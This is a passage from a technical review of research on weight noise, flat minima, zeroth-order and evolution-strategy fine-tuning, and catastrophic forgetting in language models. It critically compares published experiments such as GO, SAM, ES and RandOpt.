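Some of these experiments come close to measuring forgetting. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-13B on Alpaca and then tested its general knowledge with MMLU. It scored 51.22% with LoRA and 51.88% with Flat-LoRA, a difference close to the variation between runs. Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on elementary science questions and tested it on five college-level subjects from MMLU. Its average accuracy was 42.1% with AdamW and 42.4% with IVON.

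Neither experiment reports the score before fine-tuning. If Llama 2-13B had started at 53%, both versions would have forgotten something, and Flat-LoRA would have forgotten less. If it had started at 50%, both would have improved. The effect of the noise is small in either case.

A more direct way to reduce forgetting is to include the curvature of the old loss in the objective. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do this with LaLoRA, in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*. Before fine-tuning, they run the model on a small sample of data that stands in for its pre-training text. They use the squared gradients to estimate how strongly the old loss depends on each weight in A and B, then penalise changes to the most important weights. When they fine-tuned a Llama model on mathematics, LaLoRA gave a better balance between learning and forgetting than the other methods they tried.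 Unlike noise training, LaLoRA needs data that represents the old abilities.

A search found no 2026 papers that add weight noise during fine-tuning and measure what the model forgets. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) and *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) add Gaussian noise to models after pre-training to see how much it damages them, but don't use it in fine-tuning.

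*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining* offers a useful way to run the missing experiment, by comparing models that have learned the new task about equally well. The researchers fine-tune each pre-trained model with a range of settings and record the lowest fine-tuning loss it reaches. They take the highest of these losses as a target that every model can meet, then compare the pre-training loss of the versions that meet it.

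Noise makes the new data harder to fit. In Zhang and colleagues' aircraft task, SGD fitted 100% of the training pictures and NSO fitted 95.8%. The weights of a model that has learned less may also have moved less, and the model could forget less for that reason alone. To separate this from any direct effect of noise, researchers could fine-tune one model with and without noise at several learning rates, then compare runs with the same loss on the new task. They should also check whether the model still refuses harmful requests, which none of the main experiments with Flat-LoRA, EFlat-LoRA, IVON or NSO measured.

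## Can random weight noise find better fine-tuned models?

The methods described so far use noise to make a model robust. The same noise can also be used to search for weights that work better on a new task. The search changes the weights at random, scores each changed model on the task, and either keeps the changes that help or moves the weights in their direction. It uses only these scores, so it avoids the backward pass of gradient training. Researchers have fine-tuned models with billions of weights this way, but they disagree about how much those models forget.

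### How two scores replace a gradient

Training that uses loss values but no gradients is called zeroth-order optimisation. Let u be a list of independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1, so that σu is the weight noise of earlier sections. The optimiser measures the loss at θ + σu and at θ − σu, and estimates the gradient as

ĝ = [L(θ + σu) − L(θ − σu)] / (2σ) × u.

It then moves the weights along u towards the side with the lower loss, and moves them further if the difference is larger.

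In the earlier example, one weight is at 0.05 in a bowl with curvature 100, so the true gradient is 5. With σ = 0.1 and u = 1, the two losses are 1.125 and 0.125, and the estimate is 5. With u = 2 the estimate is 20, and with u = 0.5 it is 1.25. In general the estimate is 5u², which averages 5 because u² averages 1.

For a loss that isn't a simple bowl, the average of ĝ is the gradient of the smoothed loss, not of the ordinary loss. To see why, treat the smoothed loss as an average of L(w) over noisy weights w = θ + σu. Changing θ doesn't change L(w), only the probability of drawing w. For a Gaussian, the slope of the log-probability with respect to θ is (w − θ)/σ², which equals u/σ. Therefore

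∇L_smooth(θ) = E[L(θ + σu) u] / σ.

Since −u is as likely as u, the gradient also equals −E[L(θ − σu) u] / σ. The average of these two expressions is E[ĝ], so zeroth-order training lowers the same objective as GO, including the penalty on total curvature.

Unlike GO, it can also train directly on the number of correct answers, because that number, averaged over Gaussian noise, changes smoothly with θ.

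The drawback is that the estimate is very erratic. It always points along u, which is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, and for a model with 7 billion weights it is typically tens of thousands of times too long. The optimiser therefore has to take tiny steps and let the errors average out. However, the method saves a lot of memory. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* cites an earlier experiment that fine-tuned a 30-billion-weight model on one graphics processor, where gradient training needed eight.

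### Does zeroth-order training find flatter models?

Zhang and colleagues prove that zeroth-order training finds flat minima under strict conditions. The loss must be convex, so its minima form a single connected region, and its gradient, curvature and third derivative must change at a limited rate. The flattest minima are those where the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, has the smallest trace. After a number of steps proportional to d⁴/τ², where d is the number of weights, training on average reaches a trace within τ of that smallest value and a loss within about τ/d² of its minimum.

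For 7 billion weights, d⁴ is about 2 × 10³⁹. Real training may need far fewer steps, since this is an upper bound, but the theorem gives no practical guarantee for a language model, whose loss also isn't convex. The same proof method should extend to gradient descent with gradients computed at noisy weights, the simplest form of GO. Zhang and colleagues leave that for later work.

Their experiments support the theorem best where its conditions hold. On two convex classifiers with 10,000 weights, zeroth-order training reached about the same accuracy as gradient descent and a lower trace. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million weights, to classify sentences by sentiment or topic, using 32 or 256 examples per class. They used the whole training set at every step because training on random batches can itself flatten a model. They estimated the trace from the rise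 in loss under 100 draws of noise with σ = 0.0001.

Zeroth-order training and plain gradient descent both reduced the trace on RoBERTa, but gradient descent usually ended with a smaller trace, lower loss and better accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradient descent's large learning rate itself had a flattening effect. Noise may well have flattened the model in zeroth-order training, but on this evidence a developer wouldn't choose that method to get a flatter language model.

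*More Than Memory Savings* (2025) goes further, arguing that zeroth-order training should cause less forgetting because it favours flat minima, which reduce forgetting. Experiments with evolution strategies, a closely related method, have been a harder test of this reasoning.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) score many noisy copies of a model before each update. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion. One step goes as follows:

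1. Make 30 copies of the model, each with its own noise σuₙ.
2. Have every copy answer the training questions, always choosing the most likely token, and compute its reward.
3. Subtract the mean reward from each copy's reward and divide by the standard deviation, which gives a score Zₙ.
4. Add (α/30) × ΣZₙuₙ to the original weights, where α is the learning rate.

Training moves the weights towards the noise added to copies with above-average rewards and away from the noise added to the others. In a test that rewarded short answers, the noise had a standard deviation (σ) of 0.001 or 0.0015.

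Qiu and colleagues compared ES with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that sample answers and use gradients to make the rewarded ones more likely. The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Averaged over seven models, ES raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, PPO by 17.9 and GRPO by 21.4. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, improved from 0.1% to 14.4% with ES but never exceeded 0.5% with PPO or GRPO.

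A second group could not reproduce the advantage. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES code with a different implementation of GRPO. These are the Countdown results for the two models that both groups tested:

| Model | Experiment | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
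| | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

GRPO's accuracy differs between the experiments by 25 to 42 points, so much of ES's original advantage probably came from a weak GRPO baseline. On three other mathematics benchmarks, Abdi and colleagues found ES within about four points of GRPO, which is surprisingly close for a method that searches more than a billion dimensions using 30 random directions.

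ES also has to run 30 different sets of weights, which is slow on graphics processors for the same reason as giving each training example its own noise in GO. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each weight matrix as ABᵀ, where A and B are thin random matrices. A processor can then compute Wx with shared weights for every copy and add A(Bᵀx), which takes little extra computation. Each draw covers few directions, but A and B are new every time, so the combined update isn't confined to a small set of directions, unlike noise on LoRA's matrices. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that in a simplified model with matrices 4,096 wide, even the thinnest version adds only 0.098% to the variance of the update.

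### Do evolution strategies forget more?

Qiu and colleagues expected ES to preserve old abilities. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to give short answers, ES with σ = 0.0015 reached a slightly higher reward than the best GRPO run (0.919 against 0.911), and its KL divergence from the original model was about half that of the GRPO run. Citing Chen and colleagues, they also suggested that models trained with ES should degrade less in later fine-tuning because ES selects for robustness to noise.

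Abdi and colleagues found the opposite when they directly measured an ability the model had before fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO, but with ES it fell by about 10% from its best value, and it kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off at around 200 steps. After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO.

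The update rule explains much of this distance. ΣZₙuₙ is a sum of random vectors, and nearly all of its length is perpendicular to any useful direction. With 30 copies and a learning rate of 0.0005, which Qiu and colleagues used in one run, each step changes a typical weight by 0.0005/√30, or about 0.00009. If the steps are roughly independent, 500 of them change it by √500 times as much, or about 0.002. This is like adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.002 and leaving it in the model. Qwen2.5-7B had already started to lose coding ability at that noise level, and smaller models degrade at lower levels.

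Step 3 may also explain why the forgetting continued after the learning stopped. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the updates the same size even when the copies' rewards differ only by chance, so the weights keep drifting.

ES can favor flat regions and still cause this kind of forgetting because, like other noise in fine-tuning, it smooths only the objective for the new task. The preference for flatness is also weak at these settings, since the curvature penalty at σ = 0.001 is 100 times smaller than at GO's σ = 0.01. A model can therefore drift far through regions that are flat for Countdown but less flat for other tasks.

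But a large drift doesn't always do damage. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticises Abdi and colleagues for relying on one model, one small training set and one test of old abilities. Its own comparison, in the easier of two settings, covers three models and five tasks outside the training data. It uses Pass@32, which counts a question as solved if any of 32 sampled answers is right. Average Pass@32 rose under ES and fell under GRPO for all three models. With a majority vote over the 32 answers, ES also beat both GRPO and the original models on average. Pass@32 favours varied answers, though, so a model could improve on it while its usual single answer gets worse.

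*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) trained models on several tasks in turn and measured how much their output probabilities shifted. For ES, the average shift on the other tasks was 0.53 times the shift on the task being trained, compared with 0.23 times for GRPO. The ES ratio varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.41). This result and the distances measured by Abdi and colleagues both indicate that ES makes less targeted changes, though a shift in probabilities isn't necessarily a loss of ability. How much ability the model loses probably depends on the width of the original model's basin and on how long training continues after the reward levels off.

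### Keeping the best of thousands of random changes

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried an even simpler search, with no updates at all. Their method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 noisy copies of a model, using σ = 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003, and scores each on 200 training questions. It keeps the best 50, which then answer new questions by majority vote. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, where the chemistry task is to classify reactions:

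| Method | Majority vote | Countdown | GSM8K | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 10.0% | 79.8% | 38.5% |
| Original model | Yes | 12.8% | 82.5% | 43.2% |
| GRPO | No | 32.6% | 83.2% | 49.7% |
| ES | No | 55.6% | 85.8% | 52.9% |
| RandOpt | Yes | 58.4% | 87.1% | 42.3% |
| ES | Yes | 61.9% | 87.9% | 39.8% |

RandOpt beat GRPO on both mathematics tasks, but the comparison favours RandOpt because it voted over several answers per question, while GRPO gave only one. Voting alone doesn't explain the Countdown result, since it added less than three points to the original model's score. In chemistry, RandOpt did no better than voting with the original model.

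Many of the gains were superficial. Gan and Isola broke down the GSM8K result in a run with 3,000 copies. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model found the right number but wrote it in a format that the strict checker rejected. On another 12.3%, it got the number wrong and RandOpt got it right.

Running a vote among 50 models takes a lot of compute, so Gan and Isola also fine-tuned the original model on the winners' answers. This single model scored 84.3% on GSM8K and kept a little over half of the gain.

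They call the region around a large model's weights a thicket because it contains so many improved copies. With σ = 0.005, the share of noisy copies that matched or beat the original on GSM8K rose from 0% for a model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for one with 32 billion. Part of this trend may reflect wider basins in larger models. The smallest model does have better copies at lower noise levels, since RandOpt raised its GSM8K score from 39.9% to 54.1%. σ = 0.005 may have been too much noise for it. Counting ties as successes also raises the share for models that the noise barely changes. However, the share of copies that improved by at least five points grew with model size too.

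The copies that score best on a task tend to be specialists. Across seven tasks, a copy's rank on one task was a poor predictor of its rank on another, especially for large models, and Gan and Isola report that the copies that improved most on one task often got worse at others. Choosing copies by their score on a single task can therefore cause forgetting, even though each copy's weights have moved only a short way in a random direction.

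In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the search on 18 models, making 300 noisy copies of each and testing the best 20 on separate questions. On GSM8K, they found improved copies for 12 models. On average, only a fifth of the selected copies still beat the original, so much of the apparent success during selection was luck.

Gröger and colleagues also suggest an explanation for the thickets: fine-tuning mostly gives a model a constant push towards something it can already do, and random noise sometimes supplies a similar push. In their experiments, adding one vector to the activations of each layer, the same for every input, improved the models' average accuracy on 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as LoRA did. To test the explanation, they measured how far they could rescale or rotate the vector before it lost half its effect on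 a behaviour, such as answering in a particular language. Random search never found an improved copy of the model in the quarter of cases where the vector tolerated the least change, but found one 17% of the time in the quarter where the vector tolerated the most.

### How much noise does a search need?

A search can only choose between noisy copies of a model if their scores differ. With 200 training questions, each worth half a point, a copy must change at least one answer before its score differs from the original's. For stability, the noise should instead leave the scores unchanged.

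The curvature formula gives a rough idea of how the two needs differ. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on the new task. The loss of a noisy copy changes by about

σ‖g‖z + ½σ² Tr(H),

where z is a Gaussian number with standard deviation 1 that depends on the copy. The first term is luck, which averages to zero, and the second is damage that all copies share. The luckiest of 5,000 copies has z of about −3.7, so its loss falls by 3.7σ‖g‖ − ½σ² Tr(H). This gain is largest at

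σ = 3.7‖g‖ / Tr(H),

and at that point the best copy improves by exactly as much as the average copy gets worse. The best noise level for a one-off search is therefore one that does noticeable harm on average, which is too much for a model that has to stay stable.

The formula is only a guide because it describes a smooth loss with positive total curvature, whereas the experiments count right answers. Gan and Isola also found tasks on which most noisy copies of a large model improved. Still, the noise levels in use roughly match the formula's predictions. RandOpt's range of 0.001 to 0.003 starts in the flat region that Chen and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B and ends where coding scores had fallen by eight points. ES can work at the lower end because it adds up small differences over hundreds of steps.

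Random search can still find improvements in a flat region if the flatness and the search concern different losses. The search needs a slope on the new task's loss, while low curvature reduces the shared damage and allows more noise. Gan and Isola point out that pre-training averages over many tasks, so its loss can be flat where the loss on a single task is not. They demonstrated this with a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. After the network was trained on several kinds of curve, its noisy copies continued a straight line in many ways, and some fitted much better than the original. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, and none of its noisy copies did better.

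## Does noise in pre-training reduce later forgetting?

In the only published test of GO, a small language model trained with weight noise forgot about a quarter less than one trained without it when both were fine-tuned on the same data. The same paper's comparisons with SAM and dropout support GO less clearly, and they conflict with Chen and colleagues' explanation of why it works.

### The main experiment

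In the pre-training experiment introduced earlier, Chen and colleagues trained one copy of a 127-million-weight GPT-2 model with AdamW and another with GO (σ = 0.01). Both learned from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for 300,000 steps, with settings from nanoGPT, a widely used set of training code. These are their scores before and after noise-free fine-tuning on Alpaca:

| Test | AdamW, before | GO, before | AdamW, after | GO, after |
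|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText, NLL (lower is better) | 2.94 | 2.97 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| LAMBADA, perplexity (lower is better) | 38.3 | 40.8 | 94.1 | 80.1 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 32.4% | 32.9% | 26.8% | 28.3% |
| HellaSwag | 40.2% | 38.0% | 39.8% | 37.8% |
| SST-2 | 51.4% | 57.7% | 51.7% | 57.1% |
| WinoGrande | 50.9% | 51.6% | 49.8% | 51.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 44.1% | 41.2% | 44.0% | 42.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.2% | 18.9% | 23.6% | 21.8% |

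The loss on web text rose by 0.55 in the AdamW model and 0.40 in the GO model, which is 27% less forgetting. GO's loss started 0.03 higher than AdamW's and ended 0.12 lower. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, also fell less with GO (4.6 points) than with AdamW (5.6 points).

The other benchmarks add little evidence about forgetting. SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews) and WinoGrande (which of two things a pronoun refers to) have two possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 50%. The ARC tests are science questions, mostly with four options, and every score on ARC-Challenge is below the 25% expected from guessing. Apart from LAMBADA, no accuracy score fell by more than 1.1 points in either model, so there was hardly any forgetting for GO to prevent. After fine-tuning, each model did better on three of the six accuracy scores.

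Chen and colleagues also suggest that GO has a useful side effect, because before fine-tuning it beat AdamW on LAMBADA accuracy, SST-2, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. But on three of those four tests, at least one of the models scored near or below chance. On HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, where both models scored clearly above chance, AdamW led by 2.2 and 2.9 points.

A model could forget less simply because it learns less from the new data. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues plotted the loss of the GO and AdamW models on Alpaca during fine-tuning, and the two learned at nearly the same rate. This makes the main result more convincing, although they don't report the same check for other datasets or other pairs of methods.

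### What the noise costs

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the same kind of model for 40,000 steps with AdamW, GO, SAM and continuous dropout. GO finished with a loss of 3.11, compared with 3.05 for AdamW. The gap was half as large at the end of the 300,000-step run, so GO's disadvantage before fine-tuning shrinks with longer training, at least at this model size.

They also measured each model's loss under Gaussian noise of increasing strength:

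| Noise, σ | AdamW | GO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 | 3.11 |
| 0.005 | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| 0.01 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| 0.02 | 3.68 | 3.19 |
| 0.035 | 7.41 | 3.52 |

Surprisingly, the row for σ = 0.01 shows that GO was no better than AdamW after 40,000 steps, even though GO trains on the average loss at exactly this noise level and AdamW trains without noise. The noise raised the loss by 0.02 in the GO model and 0.08 in the AdamW model, but GO's loss was higher to begin with, which cancelled the benefit. SAM with ρ = 1.0 reached 3.12 and dropout with σ = 0.1 reached 3.10, both slightly better than GO on the objective GO was trained for.

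GO has an advantage only under noise stronger than it was trained with, but there the advantage is very large. Training seems to have reached a much flatter region but not yet the lowest loss available there, which fits the slow start described earlier. Longer training would probably help. If noise raised the loss by the same amounts in the 300,000-step models, GO's loss at σ = 0.01 would be 2.99 and AdamW's 3.02.

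### How GO compares with SAM and dropout

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 40,000-step models on four datasets: Alpaca, C4 (filtered web pages), and the OLMo project's mathematics and code collections. They recorded the loss on OpenWebText at several tuning distances, given in units of √d × 10⁻⁵. For 127 million weights, √d is about 11,270, so a value of 5 in their table is a distance of 0.56 and a value of 35 is a distance of 3.9.

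The table below compares the rise in OpenWebText loss at the shortest distance with the rise under random noise with σ = 0.01, which moves the weights by about 113. Alpaca is missing because one of its rows looks wrong, as explained below.

| Pre-training | Noise, 113 | C4, 0.56 | Mathematics, 0.56 | Code, 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
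| SAM, ρ = 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Dropout, σ = 0.1 | 0.04 | 1.18 | 0.19 | 1.26 |
| Dropout, σ = 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| GO, σ = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

GO greatly reduced forgetting compared with AdamW, by a factor of about 6 to 11. But SAM with ρ = 1.0 reduced it even more. Chen and colleagues conclude that GO is better than SAM at preventing forgetting, and their table supports this only when fine-tuning moves the weights further. These are the losses after fine-tuning on C4:

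| Distance | AdamW | SAM, ρ = 1.0 | GO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 | 3.08 | 3.11 |
| 0.56 | 3.51 | 3.10 | 3.15 |
| 1.1 | 4.90 | 3.26 | 3.37 |
| 1.7 | 6.26 | 3.59 | 3.84 |
| 2.3 | 7.13 | 4.47 | 4.55 |
| 2.8 | 7.71 | 5.86 | 5.35 |
| 3.4 | 8.16 | 7.21 | 6.07 |
| 3.9 | 8.53 | 8.26 | 6.69 |

SAM has the lower loss at distances up to 2.3, and GO has the lower loss beyond that. The same is true on code. On mathematics, GO already has the lower loss at 2.3, with 3.56 against 3.66. On Alpaca, the two methods have equal losses at the short distances, first 3.16 and then 3.31.

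Most of GO's lead is therefore in a range that few developers would care about. When GO overtakes SAM on C4, the typical probability of the right next token has fallen from about 4.5% to 0.5% with GO and 0.3% with SAM, which is too low for anyone to release either model. In the main experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca left the loss at 3.37 to 3.49, and at losses like these SAM usually matches or slightly beats GO. The main exception is mathematics, where GO's lead begins while both models are still usable.

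However, SAM had an advantage in this comparison because it used twice as much computation as GO for the same 40,000 steps. With that much computation, a model trained with GO could have had 80,000 steps and started fine-tuning from a lower loss. But Chen and colleagues tried only two values of ρ for SAM, and the larger one was far better at reducing forgetting, so an even larger ρ might have been better still. They tried only one value of σ for GO, so neither method was necessarily at its best. On this evidence, GO gives a similar benefit with half the computation, and it isn't clear which method would do better with equal computation and equally careful tuning.

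### Does noise tolerance predict forgetting?

Chen and colleagues claim a "strict correspondence" in which models that are harmed less by Gaussian noise also forget less in fine-tuning. GO and AdamW fit this pattern, but dropout does not.

The model trained with dropout at σ = 0.1 tolerated noise much better than the AdamW model. At a noise level of 0.025, its loss was 3.45, compared with 4.62 for AdamW. (The paper's table labels this row σ = 0.4, but its starting loss of 3.06 matches the σ = 0.1 model elsewhere in the table.) Yet it forgot more than twice as much as the AdamW model after a short fine-tuning step on C4 or code. On mathematics, it did slightly better than AdamW at the two shortest distances and much worse at longer ones. At a distance of 3.9, its loss on OpenWebText was between 10.4 and 12.9, depending on the fine-tuning dataset. For comparison, a model that gave all 50,257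 GPT-2 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8.

Stronger dropout gives another counterexample. The model trained with dropout at σ = 0.4 had the smallest rise in loss of any model under noise of σ = 0.01, and only GO did better at the highest noise level. But at short distances, the dropout model forgot several times as much as SAM with ρ = 1.0, which tolerated noise less well.

The difference between average and worst-case curvature could explain both cases. Dropout may have lowered the average curvature without flattening the steep directions that fine-tuning can follow, and it may even have made them steeper. SAM is designed to flatten those directions. Compared with AdamW, SAM with ρ = 1.0 only halved the damage from noise but cut the damage from a short fine-tuning step to roughly a twentieth. This explanation is untested because Chen and colleagues did not measure the curvature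 along the fine-tuning directions.

Noise tolerance is still somewhat informative about forgetting. The AdamW model was the least tolerant of noise and among the worst for forgetting, and GO was among the best on both. But a developer who used the noise test to choose between these six models could have picked one that forgets more than the model from ordinary training.

### Is random noise an upper bound on the damage?

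The argument for GO depends on a stronger claim, Chen and colleagues' conjecture that random noise does at least as much harm as benign fine-tuning. Their own measurements contradict this when the noise and the fine-tuning move the weights equally far. The table gives noise levels in units of 10⁻³ per weight and tuning distances in units of 10⁻⁵, so the noise in each column moves the weights 100 times as far as the fine-tuning step in the same column. The plots show the two side by side, which makes them look comparable.

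The AdamW model shows how large the difference is. Noise of length 113 raised its loss by 0.08. Damage grows with the square of the length, and a step of 0.56 is 200 times shorter, so random noise of that length should raise the loss by

0.08 / 200² = 0.000002.

Fine-tuning on C4 raised the loss by 0.46 at the same step length, about 230,000 times as much. The curvature is about 2.9 along the C4 step and averages about 0.000013 over all directions. At twice the distance, the loss rose by 1.85, almost exactly four times as much, so over this range it behaves like the simple bowl described earlier.

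This gap remains in the GO model. By the same calculation, fine-tuning on C4 did about 80,000 times as much damage to it as random noise of equal length would have. The ratio is rough because both GO numbers are rounded to the nearest 0.01, but rounding could not bring it near 1.

The units might be a misprint, but this seems unlikely. As printed, a typical weight moves by between 0.00005 and 0.00035. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, the longer of the two runs moved a typical weight by about 0.00004, so the printed units are plausible. The claim would fail even if the noise and fine-tuning steps had equal lengths in each column. In the column for the shortest step, noise raised the AdamW model's loss to 3.07, while fine-tuning raised it to 3.51 on C4, 3.39 on mathematics and 3.59 on code.

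Chen and colleagues call data benign only if it is similar to the original training data, so their claim could also be defended by excluding code and mathematics. That defence is weaker for C4, which consists of general web pages, as OpenWebText does. If C4 is too different to count as benign, the claim would cover very little of the fine-tuning that developers do.

GO can still work without this claim because it penalises curvature in every direction, including the steep ones. The measurements suggest that it flattened the fine-tuning directions even more than the average direction. At σ = 0.01, the rise under noise was a quarter of AdamW's, while the rise after a short fine-tuning step was between a sixth and an eleventh of AdamW's. This result favours GO, but it doesn't follow from the argument about random noise.

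### A doubtful row in the results

The results for AdamW on Alpaca are hard to believe. They are almost the same as the results for AdamW under random noise, at all eight points:

| Value in the table | After noise | After Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 3.07 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| 15 | 3.29 | 3.28 |
| 20 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| 25 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 30 | 6.08 | 5.95 |
| 35 | 7.41 | 7.41 |

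The noise is 100 times as long as the fine-tuning step in every row, so there is no reason for the numbers to agree. Nothing similar happens with AdamW on the other three datasets, or with the GO and dropout models on Alpaca. If the Alpaca column were right, AdamW would forget less than GO on Alpaca up to a distance of 2.3. At 1.7, for example, AdamW's loss would be 3.28 and GO's would be 3.45. That would contradict the main experiment, where GO forgot less on the same dataset.

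The most likely explanation is that a second noise measurement is in the wrong place in the table, but the paper doesn't mention any problem. If so, GO's advantage over AdamW on Alpaca is larger than the table shows. Until someone corrects or repeats the measurement, the 300,000-step experiment is better evidence about Alpaca.

Chen and colleagues' claim that forgetting is worse when the new data differ more from the old is also doubtful. At the shortest distance, the GO model forgot least after training on C4, the dataset most like its original training text. From a distance of 1.1 onwards, it forgot most after training on C4, and by 3.9 its loss was 6.69, compared with 5.18 for code and 4.57 for mathematics. A model has little left to learn from text it already fits, so moving it that far on C4 may take an unusually high learning rate, which could itself damage the model. The paper doesn't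 make clear how the models reached each distance.

### Equal distance is not equal learning

Comparing models at the same tuning distance can also mislead, because the same distance may change some models' outputs less than others'. Suppose GO doubles the size of a model's weights without changing its outputs, as could happen when training with a fixed σ. A fine-tuning distance of 0.56 would then be half as large relative to the weights and would change the outputs less. The model would seem to forget less at every distance, but it would also have learned less from the new data.

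Chen and colleagues do not report the size of the weights. The main experiment is less open to this objection, because the two models learned Alpaca equally fast and GO still forgot less. But for C4, mathematics and code, Chen and colleagues report only the loss on the old data. A fairer test would compare models that have learned the new task equally well, as *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* does for SAM in models with up to 1 billion weights. No one seems to have made that comparison for GO.

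### How far does the result extend?

All the evidence on GO comes from one architecture with 127 million weights. Chen and colleagues give one number for each model and don't report how much results vary between random seeds. The differences between GO and SAM, which are often below 0.1, could therefore be due to chance. The differences between GO and AdamW on C4, mathematics and code are probably too large to be due to chance.

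It is unclear which of the two runs had eight times the compute-optimal amount of training. If it was the shorter one, the longer run had about 60 times the compute-optimal amount, well into the range where Springer and colleagues found that small models become more fragile. GO might be more useful for such heavily trained models, but forgetting is reported too differently in the two experiments to test this.

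None of the tests measured safety, and the models had never learned to refuse harmful requests. A smaller rise in the loss on web text doesn't show that a model that had learned to refuse would keep doing so after fine-tuning.

No one appears to have published an independent replication of GO. Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest outside test in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*. They continued pre-training released versions of GPT-2 (124 million weights) and Pythia-70M on educational web pages, using Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the strength of each update across directions. One version added random perturbations to the weights before computing each gradient. Others chose the perturbation from gradients, as SAM does.

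They then rounded the weights to 4 bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. Rounding changes every weight slightly, so it resembles noise more than fine-tuning does. These are the increases in perplexity it caused, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | GPT-2 | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 3.98% | 10.96% |
| Muon with random perturbations | 3.98% | 11.13% |
| Muon with fresh gradient-based perturbations | 3.42% | 10.20% |

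Geetika and colleagues report that random perturbations made no measurable difference to forgetting. In their GPT-2 experiments, the two methods that reduced forgetting most compute a fresh gradient to choose the perturbation, as SAM does.

This counts only slightly against GO. The continued training lasted about 1,500 steps, compared with 40,000 or 300,000 for GO, and it started from models that had already settled into a solution without noise. The perturbations may also have been too small to matter. Before rounding, GPT-2's perplexity was 22.96 both with and without them, whereas GO's noise visibly raised the loss during training. The gain from gradient-based perturbations on GPT-2 was also partly illusory, because those models had slightly higher perplexity than the others before rounding and almost exactly the same perplexity after it.

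Chen and colleagues plan to try GO on models with 7 billion weights. They don't know whether flat regions become easier or harder to widen as models grow, or whether GO's slow start gets worse. The right amount of noise could also change. At σ = 0.01, the noise would move a 7-billion-weight model by about 837, more than seven times as far as it moved their small model. Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained without such noise, lost all its coding ability at a distance of about 500.

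## Is flatness the reason that some models forget less?

Flatter models forget less in several experiments, and in small models, forgetting and the curvature along the fine-tuning direction fall together. Showing that flatness causes the reduced forgetting is harder, because the methods that flatten a model also change other things about it, and two models that compute exactly the same function can differ greatly in sharpness.

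### An early claim of a link

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, claimed to be the first to find a direct link between flatness and forgetting in language models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, then trained one copy further on Open-Platypus (reasoning questions) and another on Auto-Wiki (Wikipedia sentences paired with simpler versions). They moved the weights of each model along two random Gaussian directions and averaged three measures of how steep and curved the loss was:

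| Training | Sharpness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 74.6 | 40.5% |
| Alpaca, then Open-Platypus | 76.1 | 33.5% |
| Alpaca, then Auto-Wiki | 78.5 | 23.3% |

The sharper models had forgotten more, but three models are very little evidence, because two unrelated rankings of three models would agree by chance one time in six. Sharpness also rose by only 5%, while general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. Li and colleagues measured sharpness after the forgetting had happened, so training on unfamiliar data could have caused both the forgetting and the rise in sharpness.

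Their other experiment is more useful because it changed the training method. They repeated the later training with SAM, using one pass through the data instead of two to keep the computation equal. These are the models' average scores on general benchmarks, where the Alpaca model started at 51.9:

| Later training data | AdamW | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT (conversations) | 45.8 | 51.6 |
| Open-Platypus | 45.2 | 52.2 |
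| MetaMath (mathematics) | 45.1 | 48.9 |

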